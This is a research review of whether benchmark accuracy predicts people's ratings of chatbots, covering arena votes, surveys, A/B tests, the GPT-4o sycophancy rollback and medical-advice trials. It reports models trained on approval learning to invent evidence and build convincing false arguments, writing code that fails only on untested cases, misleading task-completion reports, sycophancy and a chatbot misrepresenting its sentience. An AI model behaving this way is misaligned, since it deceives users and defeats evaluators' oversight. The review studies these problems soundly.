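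A second experiment used programming problems. A program earned a reward by passing its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs in much the same way. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
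| Reading, from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, from simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, the models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their answers more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in approval does not come from easier questions. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. Some of their programs were harder to read and failed only on cases that evaluators tended not to test.

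Readers had only three minutes for a long passage. Even before the models were trained on judged arguments, readers chose the wrong one of two answers about 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After that training, readers did worse than guessing. The experiment shows what can happen when training rewards approval people give under these conditions. It used small models and two difficult tasks, so its results can't be used to estimate how often people approve false answers from current products.

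### What changes when people can check

The same reading task also shows that people can identify the right answers, since its answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Readers accepted false answers because they could not check them properly in three minutes, so their mistakes don't show that they didn't care about the truth.

Other evidence supports the view that raters value correctness. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, raters tended to favor truthful responses, and the crowd workers in their study usually rejected the easier misconceptions even though they had no way to check them. Vodrahalli and colleagues used GPT-4o to explain Chatbot Arena votes. Its explanations included accuracy for 29% of votes, clarity for 48% and thoroughness for 39%, and a vote could have several reasons. Accuracy was most prominent for questions about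 sports and history.

These reasons are a model's guesses, made without any explanation from the voters. When the researchers later asked 50 people to explain other people's votes, the participants selected the model's suggested reason more than 70% of the time. Their agreement makes the reasons plausible but cannot confirm why the voters chose as they did. A voter might also have chosen a response because it seemed accurate when it was not.

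A direct test would ask the same people to rate an answer before and after they learned whether it was correct. *PersonaCUABench*, which tests agents that operate a computer, comes close, but its users are simulated. In 800 cases, the agent failed by the benchmark's standard to complete a task on a website, such as sending an email. When the agent delivered its work, the simulated users believed the task was done in 56% of these cases. After they saw what had actually changed on the site, they believed it in 27%.

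Part of that fall reflects misleading reports from the agents, but in many of the failures the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and the benchmark still marked the task as incomplete. Simulated users also read everything they receive, while real people may ignore evidence that an answer is wrong.

The 199 participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were free to check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. A search button sat below the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to who checked.

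Participants who checked more ordinary websites were not clearly more accurate, while those who checked other AI sources tended to give more correct answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing or contradictory search results, so ordinary searches may work better for easier facts. Some participants also rejected correct answers because they wrongly thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

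## Whether benchmark scores predict people's ratings

When researchers tuned a LLaMA model on each of a dozen datasets, FLAN's task data produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. Yet when researchers compare several finished models, those with higher benchmark scores often get higher ratings too. Both findings can be true because finished models also differ in ways other than tuning, such as size.

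### The case that they do

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject as a separate benchmark. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair of responses on a scale of 1 to 7. The requests covered common uses of a chatbot, from naming the world's tallest mountain to explaining how to make minestrone, and the researchers sorted the judgments into 55 categories.

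Schaeffer and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each benchmark and each category of human judgment. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means no such relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Most correlations were strongly positive. Tests of factual knowledge, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and parts of MMLU, were among the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with people's judgments. The researchers also predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models, and most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

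However, judgments of safety, and of how models handled attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest responses, were negatively correlated with most benchmarks, possibly because more capable models are easier to provoke. Judgments of open question answering and of language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because some of their benchmarks test question answering. Of these exceptions, it is the most relevant to factual correctness.

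Smaller studies report correlations of similar strength. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people's ratings of tuned models correlated at 0.86 with scores on exam questions and 0.80 with scores on defining words. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and users' overall satisfaction for seven models that process audio. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.98.

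How well benchmark scores predict people's ratings depends on the benchmark. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models in Basque and found that average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with people's rankings at more than 0.80. Benchmarks written in Basque correlated more strongly than those translated from English. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations, because the models that were better at Basque tended to be worse at other languages.

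### What four models can show

Four models are very few for this kind of study. The usual test of whether a correlation $r$ among $n$ models could be due to chance uses the statistic

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With four models, $t$ must exceed 4.30 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.95. With ten models, a correlation of about 0.63 is enough, and with a hundred, about 0.20. If two sets of normally distributed scores were independent, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely with four models, and one in ten correlations would be above 0.8.

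Schaeffer and colleagues' 8,800 correlations all come from the same four models, so they are far from independent, and their large number does not rule out that they agree by chance. Larger Llama 2 models generally do better on tests and write better responses. Any benchmark score that rises with model size will therefore correlate with any rating that rises with size, whether or not raters care about the ability being tested.

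The study also reports that three underlying dimensions explain the pattern of correlations, and it describes the largest as general ability. However, four models allow at most three dimensions, and random scores would also have produced three. This is because a correlation is calculated from each model's distance above or below the average, and those distances add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth.

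The successful predictions have a similar weakness. Each is based on three models from a family whose scores change fairly steadily with size, so the fourth model's scores are easy to guess. Schaeffer and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result.

The study can't show whether accuracy gained through instruction tuning carries over to people's ratings, because all four models had the same kind of SFT and preference training. Testing more models of the same kind would not fix this. The researchers chose this family partly because its members differ so little apart from size.

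### A strong correlation that misleads about tuning

The overall correlation can be very misleading. Suppose a developer tunes two base models, one small and one large, making one version of each with task data and another with chat data.

| Model | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small, task-tuned | 50 | 30 |
| Small, chat-tuned | 45 | 50 |
| Large, task-tuned | 80 | 60 |
| Large, chat-tuned | 75 | 80 |

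The average accuracy is 62.5 and the average win rate is 55. Working from each model's distance from those averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{800}{\sqrt{925 \times 1300}} \approx 0.73$$

At each model size, people prefer the less accurate version, although accuracy seems to be a good guide to what people like overall. If we subtract each size's average accuracy and average rating, so that only the effect of tuning remains, the correlation between accuracy and rating is exactly −1.

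Switching from chat data to task data raises accuracy by five points but lowers the win rate by 20 points. Based on the overall trend, a developer would expect that gain in accuracy to raise the win rate by about four points.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern resembles Wang and colleagues' results with FLAN's task data and ShareGPT's conversations, although GPT-4 was the judge there.

### Ten versions of one base model

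*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of tuning because it kept the base model fixed. It compared ten versions of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, tuned by AI agents that each chose their own data and methods. The researchers measured a version's progress by how far its score had moved from the base model's toward that of NVIDIA's own instruct version, taking the median of 12 benchmarks. Visitors to a website, some of them at a research conference, compared responses without knowing which model wrote them.

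The rank correlation between benchmark progress and ratings was 0.73. The significance threshold for ten models is about 0.65, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. With size held constant, versions that scored higher on benchmarks tended to get higher ratings, so the reversal in the invented example is not a general rule.

Some of this agreement probably reflects basic competence. Several versions gave very short answers or reached the length limit before finishing, which can lower both benchmark scores and people's ratings. The benchmarks also varied widely in how well they predicted those ratings. WildBench and Arena-Hard, in which another model grades chat responses, had correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with people's ratings. Two math competitions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30, and the version that scored best on one of them ranked eighth of ten in people's ratings.

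The results on factual knowledge cast doubt on the idea that people reward accuracy. All ten versions outscored NVIDIA's own on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers, but people rated NVIDIA's version highest. Even after an adjustment for length and formatting, only one of the ten matched it.

The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to train. When Huang and colleagues tested the new versions, the correlation between benchmark progress and adjusted ratings had fallen from 0.72 to 0.30. The change in each model's benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19 with the change in its rating. This comparison comes closest to testing whether a gain in one brings a gain in the other.

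Two of the models improved in people's ratings without a matching gain on the benchmarks. The extra training raised one model's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Its rating rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's version, while its benchmark progress rose by 4 points. The other model gained 68 points in its rating and lost 18 on the benchmarks. Much of that loss came from format, since 1,435 of its 1,584 answers on a science test lacked a final line that the scoring program reads but people don't need.

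Ten models are still too few to show whether benchmark scores predict people's ratings. The fall from 0.72 to 0.30 could be due to chance, and the true correlation could be modestly positive even though the measured one was −0.19. Each agent ran only once, on a single base model, and the ratings come from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second.

### Accuracy in 128,000 votes

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) is the largest comparison, though it does not isolate tuning. It analyzes 128,317 votes on 105 models, cast on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10, so the researchers could estimate separately how much accuracy, style and the responding model itself affected votes.

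Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly because people rejected very poor responses. If two responses came from the same model and were similar in style, an average user would prefer one scored 7 for accuracy to one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would prefer a perfect response to one scored 7 only 57% of the time. For comparison, a response one standard deviation longer would be preferred 60% of the time.

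A model's benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting people's ratings. The researchers used an index that averages seven difficult tests of knowledge, math, science and coding. A model that scored ten points higher on this index would win about 53% of the time against an otherwise identical one. With a lead of 38 points, the gap between a model near the bottom of the sample and one near the top, it would win about 61% of the time.

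These figures understate the full link between benchmark scores and people's ratings because they exclude any advantage that stronger models gain by writing more accurate or better-presented responses. In a simpler version of the analysis, controlling for the responses' features cut the benchmark effect by about half.

Benchmarks may predict people's votes only loosely, even if people care about accuracy, because a benchmark average can't capture variation in accuracy among responses from the same model. A model's benchmark index correlated at 0.66 with the average accuracy of its responses, but differences between models' averages made up only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The other 91% was among responses from the same model, and someone voting on a single response is reacting mainly to that variation.

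A single model assigned the accuracy scores. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second, stronger judge agreed on an estimated 81% of responses but often disagreed about the middle ones. Scoring errors may partly explain why 16% of users seemed to give accuracy no weight.

Users also disagree about which model is best. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that knew each user's tastes and picked the response that suited them from ten models. Users would prefer its choice to the best single model's response 65% of the time, although the models it chose averaged 63 on the benchmark index and the best single model scored 70. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and found that the correlation with the overall ranking averaged 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. Each person casts few votes compared with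 the number of possible model pairings, so much of that disagreement may be noise.

Smaller comparisons with Arena leave it uncertain how well individual tests predict its rankings. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that an average of eight skill scores, derived from many benchmarks, tracked Arena's ranking of 13 models. Among single tests, GSM8K, which covers grade-school math, correlated strongly with the ranking, while GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, correlated weakly. In *RSI Arena*, however, GPQA was one of the better predictors.

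### Satisfaction with whole products

Outside the arena, most people use a product they chose themselves, and surveys ask how satisfied they are with it.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025 about seven platforms. Respondents answered the same questions about every platform they had used in the past six months and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 5. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek received the highest ratings, with no statistically significant difference between them. The researchers contrast this result with the platforms' large differences in benchmark performance.

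That result is weak evidence that benchmarks don't matter. The comparison of platforms uses only the 237 responses from the survey's second wave, and just over 40 people completed the detailed ratings for each of Claude and DeepSeek, so only a large difference could have been detected. Respondents came mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and almost 80% of them used AI chat daily. People also tend to keep using products they like, which raises every platform's score.

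Habit seems to affect satisfaction too. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. But users did notice mistakes, and in open-ended answers about their frustrations, they most often mentioned hallucination and content filtering.

Larger surveys rank AI platforms in different orders. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) surveyed 2,711 US adults and gave six AI platforms an overall score of 73 out of 100 (*As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*, 2026). Scores for the individual platforms range only from 71 to 76 (ACSI's *Americans are Split on AI*, 2026). The polling company YouGov uses a different scale and includes former users. The table shows the four platforms covered by both ACSI and YouGov's British survey. The YouGov figures are from TechRadar's *Claude wins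 out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*.

| Platform | ACSI, United States | YouGov, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 46.5 |
| Copilot | 74 | 37.2 |
| Claude | 73 | 56.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73 | 46.0 |

Claude also led YouGov's US survey, with 59.3, so the difference in countries doesn't explain its position. Apple Intelligence, a set of features built into Apple's devices, came second with 57.7, and ChatGPT scored 53.5, according to Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*.

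The results depend heavily on who answers the survey. In the British data, ChatGPT's score was 63.7 points higher among current users than among former ones, a far larger gap than that between any two platforms in the table. The results also depend on whether the question is about satisfaction or preference. When YouGov (2026) asked British users which assistant they most preferred, ChatGPT led with 30.0%, followed by Alexa, Copilot and Gemini. Claude, which ranked first for satisfaction, was not among the top four.

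A platform doesn't have a single benchmark score to compare with its rating, because its free and paid versions may run different models. In the ACSI results, paying customers were more satisfied than others on all six platforms, by 3 to 8 points. They may have been using better models, or they may have paid because they already liked the product.

### Feedback from a working assistant

Records of what people do while using an assistant avoid some of the problems with surveys. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 7,400 cases drawn from more than 70,000 interactions with a widely used Chinese assistant. The users had agreed to share these interactions.

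In the main test of response quality, each model wrote new responses to 4,900 requests for which the assistant's original response had drawn negative feedback. The users were no longer available to rate the new responses, so a reward model trained on likes and dislikes from the same assistant classified each one as good or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its responses classified as good.

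Newer models tended to give a larger share of good responses, but not reliably. Across 16 of the models, that share correlated with release date at 0.52 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.85). Some strong models did surprisingly poorly. GPT-5.5 gave good responses 41.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models when the same reward model scored responses to three sets of English prompts.

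Release date is a crude measure of capability, and Hong and colleagues did not correlate accuracy scores with users' feedback. The results also depend on the reward model, which predicted real users' feedback correctly 77.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a small check with 30 requests per comparison, five experts preferred the responses the reward model had labeled good in 83.3% of cases. The requests are also harder than users' usual ones, because they had all gone badly once already.

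In the feedback, accuracy was the most common reason that users received a response well. The most common fault in the other responses was verbosity, which short-answer benchmarks don't measure. In side-by-side comparisons, however, longer responses tend to get more votes, so raters comparing two responses and users reading one may want different things.

### Better memory, same satisfaction

Unlike these studies, *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) deliberately changed a model's accuracy and then asked its users how satisfied they were, though it tested only one kind of accuracy, an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. Forty people talked with an AI diary companion for four months and rated all 1,872 of their sessions from 1 to 7. The version of the companion they talked with was chosen at random for each session.

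All seven versions used GPT-4.1-mini with a summary of past conversations, and six also had access to varying amounts of the conversations themselves. On standard memory tests, accuracy ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history. Satisfaction hardly changed, and no version's average differed from the summary-only version's by as much as 0.06 standard deviations of a person's own ratings.

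The model with the full history rarely used its better memory in conversation, so these results don't show that users are indifferent to whether an assistant remembers them. When one user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, the model replied "That sounds like a perfect way to unwind" and mentioned none of the music, though it could name Bruno Mars and several Japanese artists when asked directly. Across 72 moments when users referred to something from earlier, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts but used only 7.9% of those facts in its replies.

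People rated sessions 0.56 standard deviations higher when a reply showed that the model remembered. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from just 48 sessions and those successes were not randomly assigned. Success on the direct questions was not linked to satisfaction in the same sessions.

The study has other limits. Users or Luke explicitly mentioned earlier conversations in only about 3.5% of sessions, so even a perfect memory had few chances to raise the average rating. The main analysis left out 11 people, most of whom gave nearly the same rating every time. All but three of the 40 participants were women, and keeping a diary is an unusual use of a chatbot. The facts were also about the users' own lives and conversations, so they could check them from memory, whereas a user who asks which planet has the shortest day may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

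## Accuracy and satisfaction in live products

Raising a model's benchmark accuracy by five points may not raise the accuracy of the answers users get by the same amount, because the product changes how the model behaves and users describe their problems in their own words. Users also decide for themselves what to do with a response. The company mostly sees whether they liked it and whether they came back.

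### From the tested model to the product

Researchers usually test commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests directly to the model. In a chat product, the company adds a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The product may also search the web, use memories of earlier conversations, or send different requests to different models.

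In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website. They asked each question five times by each route between March and May 2026. The questions came from nine benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the knowledge test AA-Omniscience.

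All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by 3.4 points on average. The losses ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The largest loss was about equal to the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The websites were also slightly less consistent, with two attempts at the same question both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

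Some models from the same company even swapped ranks. The table shows one example from BBQ, a test of social bias, and one from WinoGrande, the pronoun test.

| Test | Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

On MMLU, where scores ranged from about 92% to 96%, the API and website rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings were nearly identical (0.96). Large differences in factual knowledge therefore carried over from the API to the website, while leads of a point or two often did not.

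The 3.4-point average is a poor estimate of how much factual accuracy users lose. Two of the three largest gaps came from a sycophancy test, in which a model loses points for siding with the person asking in both versions of the same dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on the website than through the API, so the product was much more agreeable. The researchers also turned off memory and, where they could, web search, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy that search could add to a product.

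The cause of the accuracy gap between the websites and the API is unclear. Companies do not confirm that both use exactly the same model. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as the websites', but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Adjusting the randomness of the responses did not significantly affect accuracy, and adjusting the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the tests.

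Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, studied the effect of personalization, which the later comparison excluded. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste prompts into their own accounts, then compared the responses with repeated API responses from the same models. The responses from users' accounts varied more. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API responses and 35% of account responses. On one medical question from MMLU, the account responses included all four answer options.

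Only two of the thirteen prompts came from MMLU, and the researchers chose questions on which the API's answers already varied. The results show that the answer to a factual question can differ between a person's account and the API, but not how often this happens or how much it lowers accuracy.

To test more questions, the researchers simulated ten users by adding either other people's past chats or a user profile to the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower on 514 MMLU questions with these simulated users than without personalization. The drop might be smaller for real users, because randomly chosen chats may distract a model more than a person's own history would.

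### What companies can observe

Companies rarely learn whether an answer was true. They can record how people react and run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current version of a product or a new one and compare the two groups' behavior. Each of the usual signals can fail to reveal a false answer.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Strong approval or annoyance | Errors nobody noticed, and the views of people who never react |
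| Repeated or reworded requests | Answers that plainly failed | Convincing errors, which give people no reason to ask again |
| Length of conversation | Continued interest | Whether the person is being helped, entertained or misled |
| Return visits | The product's overall appeal | Which answers were correct, and the effect of habit |
| Choice between two responses | Which one people like more | Errors that both responses share or that people can't check |

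Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that unnoticed errors may become more common as products improve, because people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested what happens when a company trains a model to earn positive reactions. Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on a response, and do so for about 0.1% of responses. New users who gave hearts more often were more likely to be active the following week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. People who like a product may both react more and return more, so this doesn't show that better responses brought them back.

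The researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses would get hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train Llama 3 70B. In a live A/B test, they compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
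|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. Responses became more cheerful without getting longer. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, because people often give a heart when a conversation is ending and the model had learned to say goodbye. The helpfulness score, which reflects expert raters' preferences, fell as hearts increased.

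Hearts contained some information about accuracy, because people gave them to factual answers that seemed correct. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, so training on its predictions could not improve accuracy much. Han and colleagues recommend combining this model with separate checks, including one for factuality. They did not report whether the responses in the live test became more or less accurate.

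Measuring success by engagement can reward false statements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average. The false claims may not have caused people to continue, but a company that looked only at length would have rated those conversations highly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a method for improving chatbots that play characters, in which developers A/B tested every model update and used the breadth and depth of engagement as their main measures of success. Those measures may suit a product meant to entertain, but they don't show whether its statements are accurate.

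It is uncertain how much such tests shape models. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, points out that an A/B test provides only one bit of information about each proposed update, which is whether to keep it. Its author therefore doubts that these tests have played a major role so far, but expects this to change. People's reactions influence a model far more when it is trained on them directly, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

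### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

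Before its release, the combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's test datasets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

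The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more detailed account on May 2, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the ratings had probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses, and that memory also increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each change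 contributed.

OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also promised several changes to its release checks:

- **New tests.** Sycophancy would become part of the evaluation before each release.
- **Reasons to block a release.** Problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could stop a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.
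- **More human judgment.** Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to try them.

The second of these matters most for factual correctness. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is less certain to help, because a user who never discovers an error may stay satisfied for years.

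Neither account reports whether the model gave more false answers after the update. A model that validates people's doubts may also confirm their mistaken beliefs, but OpenAI described the problem as one of personality and did not publish accuracy scores for the two versions.

### No direct test of accuracy

No published A/B test seems to have measured whether users become more satisfied or more likely to return when only a chatbot's factual accuracy improves. The closest studies changed something related, such as the diary companion's memory of past conversations.

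*SERM* (2026) reports an A/B test of a model that judges how relevant search results are. The new model reduced negative feedback by 1.2% and the rate at which people changed their queries by 0.08%. It raised the share of users who returned within 14 days by 0.036%, a tiny but statistically significant gain. People seem to respond when a product works better, but a relevant search result can still be factually wrong.

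*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes live tests of coding agents. User satisfaction was 5.86% higher with Claude 4 Sonnet than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.83% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude 4 Sonnet. Having the agent make a plan raised satisfaction by only 3.1%. The researchers suggest that users care more about the quality of the finished work than about how the agent produces it. This is some evidence that people reward correct work when they can check it, since faulty software often fails visibly. But the models differ in many ways besides correctness, and most factual answers are harder to check than a program.

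A small accuracy gain would also be hard to detect from reactions. Suppose, as an invented example, that an update cuts false answers from 10% of responses to 8%. Users notice a quarter of the errors, and 1% of those who notice one click thumbs-down. The rate of thumbs-down caused by errors then falls from

$$0.10 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.025\%$$

to 0.020%. If people also click thumbs-down on 0.1% of responses for other reasons, the total falls from 0.125% to 0.120%. With a million responses in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.005 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. The company would need nearly eight million responses per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

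The largest companies could easily run such a test, since ChatGPT alone receives billions of prompts a day, and they may have done so privately. But a company that runs tests of ordinary size and looks only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could reasonably conclude that cutting errors by a fifth makes no difference to its users.

### When a model knows the answer and its user does not

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured whether people end up with the right answer, using a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing each problem.

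Participants imagined they were the patient. Some had to consult one of three language models. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
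|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models were right about the conditions 95% of the time, but participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which implies a success rate of just under half. Participants with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

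On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to work from a participant's messages instead of the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

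Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required only one correct condition and so favored longer lists.

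The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated users were also a poor substitute for people. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its success on each scenario was unrelated to that of real participants.

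The data are from late 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A newer model might ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly, which would address the causes of the losses. Higher exam scores alone might not help, since the tested models could already give most of the right answers. The participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more carefully or be too worried to do so.

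People with some medical training can benefit much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model gave the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, two things that Bean and colleagues' participants found difficult. The control group also found the cases very hard, which left more room for a model to help.

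### Errors in current chatbots

Studies of deployed chatbots continue to find frequent errors, although the rates depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 45% of responses had at least one significant problem, according to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of responses, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 12,542 responses from four chatbots, also counts a clear partisan lean as a flaw, even if every fact is right.

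For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of those questions on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics.

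A fixed benchmark could easily miss the recurring problems. Chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, and described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases their answers clearly varied in quality when a question was repeated, so someone who asks only once can't know whether they got one of the better answers. The test used 22 questions, many of them about public policy, so the results can't provide an error rate for ordinary use.

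Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published corrections.

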